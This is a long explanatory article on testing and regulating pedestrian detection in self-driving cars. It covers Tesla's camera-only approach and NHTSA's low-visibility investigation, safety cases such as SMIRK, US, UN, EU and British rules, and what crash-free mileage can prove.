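The experiment would hold back whole cities and whole layouts, because setting aside a random tenth of the images would put frames from the same closure in both the development and test data. Engineers would group the recordings by city and by type of closure, develop the repair without one group, and test on that group. They would repeat this for every group, each time comparing the scores of the system without the repair, with the repair developed on the other groups, and with the repair developed on all groups. The formula above would then give the share carried over. For pedestrian detection, the score would be the miss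 rate at a fixed cut-off, with separate results for road workers. A held-out group might be a style of protective clothing.

A road test would then have to confirm the result. The company would freeze the software, list new closures in cities where its engineers had not worked on the repair, and drive past each one with a specialist at the wheel. Some runs should leave out the advance notice of planned closures, because a car might otherwise avoid a closure only because it was on the map, which would not test recognition. If the true failure rate were 1% per closure, the chance of passing 300 closures without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Passing 300 different closures without a failure would therefore be fairly good evidence of a rate below 1%, but passing the same closure 300 times would not.

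Waymo could run something like this now, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists in the cars (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). According to MyNewsLA, before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions. The reported conditions don't specify how many sites Waymo must test or require that the sites be new. If Waymo shows only that its cars now handle Burlingame and the Phoenix ramps, the DMV still won't know how they would behave at a closure the engineers haven't studied.

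## Whether more video can make up for cameras that cannot see

Retraining a detector can fix a mistake only if the sensors recorded enough information to get it right. Tesla's cars steer and brake using cameras alone, and the company is betting that cameras nearly always record enough and that a huge supply of video will teach its software to use that information. People who want several kinds of sensor think glare, fog and dust blind cameras too often for this to work. The best public evidence comes from a US investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that, despite its name, needs a person watching the road.

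### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defends relying on cameras by comparing the car to a human driver. "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," he wrote in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, and a Tesla has cameras and artificial neural nets. The argument has merit even in fog, which hides pedestrians from human drivers too. A careful driver copes by slowing down until the car can stop within the distance they can see, and a camera-only car could do the same if it knew how far it could see.

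But people who drive by sight also hit pedestrians, especially in the dark, so a system that copies them also copies some of the danger. Musk accepted this on an April 2025 call with investors, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He expected cameras and neural networks to have the "same strengths and weaknesses" as eyes and brains. He added that a good driver from California would be more likely to crash in a Manhattan blizzard, and that Tesla might therefore use different settings in snowy regions.

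Tesla's second advantage is the size of its fleet. The company has posted that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day. If 0.01% of that is in dense fog, the estimate that Bijelic and colleagues cite for North America, Tesla's cars drive about 20,000 miles in dense fog every day. Even if Tesla kept video from only one in a hundred of those miles, it would have far more fog video than any research group.

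The third part of the argument is that a car with only cameras has no other kind of sensor to contradict them. Musk wrote to Fred Lambert, editor of the news site Electrek, that Tesla's cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than signal, so removing it made the cars safer. Adding a sensor can make detection worse, as Park and colleagues found when they added a blocked camera to a lidar-and-radar detector. But Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) also quotes Musk conceding that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed when Tesla dropped its own in 2021. Lambert replies that such radars are now everywhere, which leaves cost as the stronger reason for omitting them. Musk told investors that a Tesla probably costs 20% to 25% of what a Waymo car does.

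### Glare and photon counting

Tesla told investors in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's technical description isn't public, but the name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image.

Training a detector on a camera's raw sensor readings could help a good deal. Suppose the sensor records brightness in 4,096 steps, and the camera normally reduces these to 256 to make a picture for human eyes. The sky beside a low sun reads 3,900 and a person standing in front of it reads 3,600. If the conversion turns everything above 3,500 into pure white, the person disappears from the picture. The raw readings still differ by 300 steps, which a detector trained on them could use to find the person.

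If both readings reach the maximum of 4,095, the difference between them is lost. A shorter exposure can keep them below the maximum, but it loses detail in the shade, where another pedestrian may be. Photon counting also can't remove light that a dirty windscreen scatters across the whole image. So it probably reduces the effect of glare, but the claim that it "eliminates" glare is hard to believe without test results.

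Labelled video has a similar limit. Suppose fog hides a person at 80 metres so completely that the image is the same as it would be with nobody there. Labels made using later frames can still mark where the person was, but the detector can learn from such images only how often people stand in such places. If that is one time in 10,000, the best it can do is report a one-in-10,000 chance, whether or not someone is there. More foggy video makes that estimate more precise but doesn't help the detector find the person.

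The two sides disagree about how often pedestrians are in this position and how often they leave a faint trace that a better-trained detector could use. Panwar and colleagues' results in simulated fog suggest that training can recover much of the loss, at least for vehicles within the visibility distance.

### Phantom braking

Tesla's best evidence that software can make up for missing radar comes from a problem drivers call phantom braking. From late 2021, owners of new Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts reports from about 25,900 of 695,000 vehicles. Tesla's records partly matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, so removing radar, which was supposed to prevent false alarms, may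 have caused some of them.

Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla.

Complaints had risen partly with press coverage, so some of the fall may be due to owners losing interest, though a drop this large probably reflects a real improvement. However, Tesla may have reduced false braking by making the software ignore more doubtful objects, some of which are real. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes made the software miss more objects.

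### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes under a federal order that covers crashes involving automated driving features. In one the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved an injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. It recorded the move in a second summary with the same title, dated the same day.

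| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged fault | Does not react appropriately to poor visibility | Does not detect its own poor visibility and warn the driver |

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either failed to detect that common conditions such as glare or dust were impairing its cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA learned of several crashes only from Tesla's answers to the agency, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

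When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software to detect when its cameras could no longer see well, and NHTSA is now examining this degradation detection. Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash that had killed the pedestrian seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result, because an affected crash might still have happened, and Tesla apparently expects the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March NHTSA still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it, and it is concerned about the updated version too.

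Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The limits also weaken the argument from fleet size, because twenty thousand foggy miles a day are useful for training only if Tesla can pick out the moments when its software failed. Crashes ought to be the easiest failures to find. The limits may have applied only to older records, but near misses must be harder to find than crashes.

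### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The most useful for judging cameras asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect an object and tell what it is, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. Where conditions vary in severity, Tesla has to give details such as the visibility range or the density of the fog. If Tesla has no such measurements, it has to explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions, and why.

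The distance at which a system detects a pedestrian can differ a lot from the distance at which it classifies one, as happened in Tempe. Anyone who knew both distances for a given fog could work out how fast the car can safely go in it. With the same braking rate and half-second delay as before, a car that first classifies a pedestrian at 40 metres can stop in time on a dry road from about 45 mph. At 20 metres, the limit is about 30 mph.

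Other requests concern how the software detects that its cameras can't see. Tesla must report how long the system takes to recognise fog or dust after it first comes into view, and how long the alert takes after that. For two versions of the degradation detector, it must report the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training data, and how often the detector was right and wrong. It must also explain why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

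The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Lambert, guessing from the title, thinks it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. NHTSA, which has the document, does consider it relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes, but not for the detection distances. By early December NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case, and no reply from Tesla had become public. Tesla may ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the distances may never be published.

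### Failing to see and failing to warn

The crashes are evidence of two faults that need different repairs. FSD lost or never detected vehicles ahead, and it didn't warn the driver in time that it could no longer see. Since March, NHTSA has alleged only the warning fault.

The crash summaries don't show why the sensing failed. The cameras may have recorded nothing usable, or they may have recorded a faint trace that the detector hadn't learned to use. NHTSA has asked for the video from each crash, with and without the software's markings, which could help show which of these happened. If people can find the other vehicle in raw frames from several seconds before impact, better training might have prevented the crash. If neither they nor a detector retrained on many similar scenes can find it, the car needed another sensor or a lower speed.

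Radar would probably have helped in the crashes where FSD lost a vehicle ahead, because car radar detects vehicles best in bad weather. The case for radar is much weaker in the pedestrian crash, because radar alone detects people far less well than cars. NHTSA doesn't specify in its summaries whether glare, fog or dust hid the pedestrian. This matters because lidar works well in glare but badly in fog.

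Warnings are easier to fix, because the software could alert the driver to fog as soon as visibility dropped, even with the road ahead empty. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to understand an alert and brake, the car travels 73 metres before it starts to slow and another 60 before it stops on a dry road. An alert triggered by a person standing in the lane would therefore have to come when the person was at least 133 metres away, and no camera can see that far in thick fog.

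A recall that produced earlier, louder warnings could therefore resolve the defect NHTSA alleges without changing the cameras. That might be enough for supervised driving, if drivers respond. But Tesla also wants to run cars with nobody at the wheel, where an alert is useless. The software that detects degraded cameras would then have to slow or stop the car, and detecting the problem too late would be as dangerous as not detecting it.

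### Nine crashes and no mileage

The nine crashes can't show whether cameras alone are worse than cameras with radar or lidar, because nobody has published how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. If 0.01% of Tesla's 9 billion supervised miles, or 900,000 miles, were in dense fog and all nine crashes happened there, the rate would be one crash per 100,000 miles. A rival with radar and one crash in 50,000 foggy miles would have twice that rate. But if Tesla drivers mostly switch FSD off in fog, its foggy mileage would be much smaller and its crash rate much higher.

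The July request won't fill this gap, because it covers monthly mileage by model and driving mode but not by weather. It also covers only the period since July 2024, and the fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla could estimate foggy miles from its cars' own records, but a car that fails to detect fog will record those miles as clear. Weather stations are often too far from the road to correct these errors.

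The crash count is also incomplete. By October 2025 NHTSA had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because many reports had arrived months after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may belong with the nine. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from owners. By contrast, the agency received more than a thousand complaints about phantom braking, which produced no crashes. Drivers presumably notice a sudden slowdown but not a missing warning. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that the public can learn little from the redacted federal files.

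Even if the count of nine were exact, it would be so small that a system averaging four such crashes over the same driving, or one averaging 17, could occasionally have nine by chance.

Comparing Tesla with Waymo is also difficult because a person supervises the Tesla. Drivers who brake in time prevent crashes that the software would have caused, so the crash count understates how often FSD fails to see. Waymo's cars have no driver, but Waymo takes them off the road before some storms, so a low crash count in bad weather would partly reflect how little they drive in it. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility also leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them. Most US pedestrian deaths happen after dark, so the investigation provides little evidence about the conditions in which a second kind of sensor might save the most people.

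Detection distances would be a fairer way than crashes to compare camera-only systems with those that also use radar. A laboratory could fit one car with cameras and radar, drive it toward the same dummy in the same fog with the radar on and then off, and record the distance at which the system first detects the dummy and keeps detecting it. The laboratory would need to train a separate detector for each setup on the same drives, because a detector that has learned to rely on radar does badly without it.

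## What a safety argument for pedestrian detection has to contain

Even if Tesla published its detection distances, someone would have to decide whether they were good enough, and the people who build and regulate these cars disagree about what counts as proof. A development team may offer a high score on a large test set, while a regulator may prefer a track test that anyone can repeat. Others trust only a long record on public roads, which a company can't have before it releases the car.

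Safety engineers usually want a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Railways, offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants have used safety cases for decades. The writers of a safety case start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until a measurement or document can support each. A test score then supports one narrow claim, not the safety of the whole car. The writers also list their assumptions, such as a top speed, so that others can challenge them.

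### Why checking the code is not enough

In ordinary software assurance, engineers write a specification, which might require brake pressure to rise within a tenth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal. They trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test until every line has run. A fault is a place where the code departs from the specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's established safety standard, covers hazards caused by such malfunctions.

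Engineers can't check a trained detector the way they check ordinary software, because they have no written description of a person to check it against. The detector's code is short and usually correct, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set in training. The same arithmetic runs on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road runs nearly every line of code without testing whether the detector can find a person. If the detector misses a woman under an umbrella, there is no faulty line to correct. Engineers also can't limit their retesting to the part they changed, because retraining adjusts the whole model.

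### Standards for hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), was published in 2022 and covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. It deals with triggering conditions, the features of a scene that set off dangerous behaviour. Reflective strips on a pedestrian's arms and legs were a triggering condition for the Honda and the Mazda that IIHS tested, although nothing in either car had broken.

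Engineers using the standard sort scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the team knows about them. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) summarise the next steps in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. The team checks that the car now meets its requirements in the known unsafe scenarios. It also searches for unknown unsafe scenarios and adds any it finds to the known list. The team then estimates how likely the car is to meet an unsafe scenario that nobody has found. The Turing and Good estimate, applied earlier to construction-zone failures, is one way to do this. If the remaining risk is too high, the team changes the design or the operating conditions and repeats the process.

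A newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), deals with the AI itself. It describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. The abstract of ISO's draft also mentions data quality and completeness, designs that limit the effects of failures, and the evidence a safety argument needs.

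UL 4600, which the US standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the writers of the safety case must address each one or give a reason for leaving it out. After release, the company must also track measurements that would show whether a claim has stopped being true. None of these standards sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians, so the company has to choose one and defend it.

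### From a claim about rain to the evidence

Suppose a company claims that its driverless cars detect people in time in heavy rain at dusk. The company first has to define the claim in numbers. "Heavy rain" might mean up to 10 millimetres an hour, "dusk" might mean light between 3 and 400 lux, and the car might be limited to 25 mph. By the earlier calculation, a car at that speed on a wet road needs a lasting detection at about 23 metres. The company might demand 30 metres, to leave a margin, and allow the car to detect at most 1% of people later than that. The claim can then be divided into five smaller claims.

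| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors record enough of a person at 30 metres | Track tests at dusk, under sprayed water, with dummies in different clothes | Spray and dirt thrown up by other traffic |
| The detector finds people in those recordings | Results on people, streets and dates it has never seen | Too few people who are half-hidden or in unusual clothes |
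| The car stops in time | Runs with the whole car on a wet track | Worn tyres or a more slippery surface |
| The car notices when the rain exceeds the limit | Drives in which the rain crosses the limit | An alarm that comes too late |
| The first four claims stay true | Measurements from the fleet, and new tests after every retraining | Failures that the fleet doesn't record |

The second claim depends most on labelled video. The team has to say which kinds of people and scenes the test recordings must include. There are 225 combinations of five kinds of clothing (dark, pale, high-visibility, reflective strips, and a hood or umbrella), five postures, three degrees to which the person is hidden, and three road layouts, two of them construction zones. The recordings must also show every combination in heavy rain at dusk.

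By the calculation used earlier for freeway closures, 300 different people, all detected in time, would support the overall claim. If three were detected late, the team would need about 775 people for equal support. Testing every combination this way would take at least 67,500 people. ACDC, the bad-weather collection that Mahin and colleagues used, has 1,826 labelled people in rain.

The team can test fewer combinations by choosing them so that every pair of features occurs together at least once. This can take as few as 25 combinations, which would require 7,500 people. But these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when three features combine, such as a dark coat, a bent posture and a barrier in front, so the team should add combinations that it has particular reason to think could cause failures.

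Labels can also be incomplete, because annotators, like detectors, struggle to see people in rain at dusk. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 people, and the annotators overlook 20 whom the detector also misses. If the detector misses 10 of the 980 labelled people, its measured miss rate is about 1%, but the true rate is 3%. The team can stage recordings in which actors walk through the rain carrying position trackers, so that it knows where everyone was. Two groups of annotators can also label the same clips separately. The number of people that only one group marked gives a rough estimate of how many both overlooked, though the estimate will be too low if the same people are hard for everyone to see.

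The test set must share no places, dates or people with the training data, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Developers must not have access to it either, because if they try 20 versions of a detector on the same recordings and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. The team reports the results separately by clothing, posture, how much of the person is hidden, and road layout.

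After release, the company can count how often lidar or radar picks up a person in the rain before the camera does, and how often the first lasting detection comes within 23 metres. It should decide before release what result would make it stop driving in heavy rain at dusk. The evidence applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. A retrained version may miss 10 people in 1,000, as the old one did, but not the same 10, so the team has to check which people it misses.

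### SMIRK, a published safety case

Car companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. Borg and colleagues, a group of Swedish researchers and engineering firms, published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that runs from safety requirements through data, training and testing to installation, and produces 34 pieces of evidence and argument.

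SMIRK's radar detects objects the car would hit within four seconds. A small detector with about 7.5 million parameters then searches the camera image for a person. If it finds one, a second model, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses and rebuilds that part, and a poor reconstruction counts as unfamiliar. The car brakes at full force only if the object passes this check and a few simple rules, such as one that rejects pedestrians detected in mid-air.

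SMIRK is deliberately limited to driving on a single-lane country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The data requirements cover pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, seen from every angle, at speeds from standing still to running. Bounding boxes may be at most 10% larger than the person in any dimension.

Borg and colleagues tested the detector on simulated people who were not used to develop it. Of the simulator's eight human figures, three appeared in the development data, two in the developers' own tests, and three in the final tests. Engineers from a firm that had not worked on the model ran the final tests. The table gives the final results.

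| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed person, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

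The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. Adding the anomaly detector brought false detections within the limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. But the anomaly detector also rejected real people, causing the system to miss pedestrians within 50 metres of the car in another 2,762 frames.

The anomaly detector was meant to make SMIRK safer, but most of the extra frames it caused the system to miss showed a construction worker. He was the only man in the final tests. His missed frames rose from 54 to 2,600, while the child's rose from 4,126 to 4,329 and the woman's from 74 to 87. The development data contained no construction workers, so he presumably looked unfamiliar to the detector. SMIRK also keeps rejecting anything it has rejected once, so if it rejected a worker 40 metres away, it would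 keep ignoring him until the collision. The published totals imply that within 50 metres the complete system missed the man in the tests in 8% to 9% of his images, above the 7% limit. SMIRK still met the requirement, because the limit applies to all three people together and the system rarely missed the other two at that range.

The limit on runs of misses is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results apply a limit of 3%. The complete system fails on 2.3% of runs, so it meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement. One of the numbers may be a mistake, but a reader who looked only at the conclusion would not notice the discrepancy.

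Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of features occurred. The construction worker appeared in four, and the car stopped for him each time. It hit the pedestrian in two other drives. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car started at 16 metres a second and hit her at 15.99. If it had braked immediately at the rate Uber's software allowed in Tempe, it would have slowed to about 6 metres a second before hitting her, so the braking probably started late. The researchers measured the software's delay from the radar's first alarm, so their results would not show a late alarm. Both collisions counted as passes, because the test required SMIRK only to start braking.

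The case has other limits. The 208,884 images in the final tests show only three people. The only "hidden" pedestrians are those cut off by the edge of the image, so the tests don't include anyone stepping out from behind a parked van. The team also judged the danger from a missed pedestrian easy to control because the driver can brake, but a driverless car has no driver. Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its safety case is still useful because it shows how much evidence is needed to argue that a system can safely detect even one person on an empty road.

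### The American braking test

US regulators instead set a fixed test that every new car must pass. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars and light trucks to have emergency braking that works for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The agency estimated that the rule, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 362 lives a year.

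The detailed requirements are in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The car must brake by itself for pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h (6 and 45 mph), and it must not touch the dummy in the track tests. Testers use an adult and a child dummy, and run the night tests once with low beams and once with high beams. They also drive over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks, to check that the car doesn't brake hard unnecessarily.

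Daylight tests take place at 2,000 lux or more and night tests at 0.2 lux or less, which is roughly moonlight. Light levels in between go untested, including dusk and most lit streets. Testers also avoid rain, fog, wet roads, dirty sensors and driving towards a low sun. The legal duty to brake for pedestrians applies only under these test conditions, so a car could pass every test without any evidence of how it performs in heavy rain at dusk.

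Results at intermediate light levels are hard to predict from results at the extremes. In the IIHS tests, for example, the Honda braked better for a dummy in white at 10 lux than at 20 lux.

The standard requires the system to check continuously for faults, including a loss of performance caused by something covering a sensor, and to warn the driver. This check resembles the degradation detection that NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's cars.

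The rule's future is uncertain. A trade group of carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider it in 2024 and then challenged it in court, where the case is on hold (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The group's president called the agency's decision to keep most of the rule "disastrous" and said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency explains in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also proposes a procedure for testing whether cars detect their own malfunctions. The 2029 date stands until the agency makes the change final.

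*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA estimates that two years without the rule would result in over 700 more deaths if no carmaker complied early. The real figure would be lower, since carmakers will presumably improve their systems in the meantime. NHTSA can only make a fixed test as strict as the technology can meet by the deadline, and it now believes it expected too much progress.

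### The United Nations, European and British rules

The United Nations chose safety cases for driverless cars. Its forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on 24 June 2026, the first international ones for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States, and a country has to write it into its own law before it applies there.

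Both drafts require the maker to write a safety case and to have a safety management system (company procedures for finding and reducing risks). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also lists testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, followed by monitoring after release. A session report on the same site records that the drafts rely on these more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance measure.

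This approach suits a driverless car better than a handful of track tests, because a maker that wants its cars to drive in heavy rain at dusk has to provide evidence for those conditions. But it depends much more on the skill of the officials who read the case, so two countries could reach different conclusions from the same documents. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

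The European Union has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. Authorities audit the maker's safety management, examine its safety documents and have the vehicle tested, and the maker must report serious incidents after release. The rules originally limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. They also suggest a target of no more than one death per 10 million hours of driving, or one per 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph.

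For ordinary cars, the EU has required pedestrian emergency braking on all new models sold since July 2026. The basic pedestrian test takes place in daylight on a dry road, so in this respect the American rule is stricter. Euro NCAP, a consumer rating programme, does test at night, but makers don't have to take part.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is hard to turn into a miss rate, because nobody has measured how often careful drivers fail to notice a pedestrian in the rain. The act also requires one company to take legal responsibility for how each self-driving vehicle behaves. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with passenger trials beforehand.

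### When a safety case is written to persuade

A company usually writes its safety case when it already wants to release the product. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to signs that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

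The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official investigation, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. People could make the same assumption about a driverless fleet that has driven millions of miles without incident.

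Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent assessor should check them, as UL 4600 requires. An assessor can ask why a requirement changed from 1% to 3%, or look up which man the anomaly detector kept rejecting. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had endorsed the work without checking it properly. So besides being independent, the assessor of a pedestrian detector would need the raw results, including failed runs, and a set of recordings that the developers have never seen. Ideally, the assessor's fee would not depend on whether the company likes the conclusion.

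Publishing the safety case lets outsiders do some of this work. SMIRK's is public, so anyone can find its weak points. Companies have reasons not to publish, including trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners "highly reluctant" to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a system that would only run in a simulator. The researchers removed most of the record of which partner did what, and they accept that this weakens their work.

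## What miles driven and crash counts can prove

Someone who distrusts a company's own safety case can look at how many miles its cars have driven and how often they have crashed. This record doesn't depend on a simulator or on anyone's choice of test scenes. But crashes are rare and deaths are much rarer, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a clean record is good evidence of safety.

### Three divided by the miles

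Suppose a fleet kills pedestrians at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*rn*), which is about 5% when *rn* is 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles would be less than 5%. So when a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 3/*n*. The 300 freeway closures in an earlier calculation came from the same rule, since 3/300 is 1%.

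*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, popularised the argument that test drives alone cannot establish a self-driving car's safety before release. At the time, crashes of all kinds killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show that its driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

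Pedestrian deaths are rarer than road deaths overall, so it takes more miles to test a claim about them. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the US in 2025, or 2.03 per billion miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 1.5 billion miles. The lower official count of 6,529, from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), gives almost the same answer. The table extends the calculation to claims that are harder to prove.

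| Claim about pedestrian deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below the human average, after no deaths | 1.5 billion |
| The same, after one death | 2.3 billion |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it equals the human average | 47 billion |
| The rate is below the human average in a condition that makes up 1% of miles, after no deaths in it | 150 billion |
| The same for dense fog, at 0.01% of miles | 15 trillion |

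The second row replaces the 3 with 4.7, the figure for one death. The third row uses Kalra and Paddock's result that estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The mileage in the last row is more than four years of all driving in the United States.

The last two rows assume that human drivers kill pedestrians at the same rate in the condition as elsewhere. If the human rate is higher in that condition, the company needs fewer miles to show that its cars do better. In 2024, 76% of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, a federal fact sheet. If a quarter of all driving happens in the dark, human drivers kill about 6 pedestrians per billion miles there, and 500 million night-time miles without a death would be enough. A large fleet could drive that far, but no fleet will drive the number of miles needed for fog.

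The rule also leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that nobody would develop such a car without taking precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.2 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, or bad, with 6. A good car has a 90% chance of driving 500 million miles without a death, and a bad one has a 5% chance. If engineers first gave the car a 10% chance of being bad, driving that far without a death lowers the chance to 0.6%. If they started at 50%, it falls only to 5%. Engineers have to base the starting figure on other evidence, such as a safety case, and the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

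### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, according to Waymo's safety data page. At the national rate, human drivers would kill an average of about 0.55 pedestrians over that distance, so they would have a 58% chance of killing none. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one to be meaningful.

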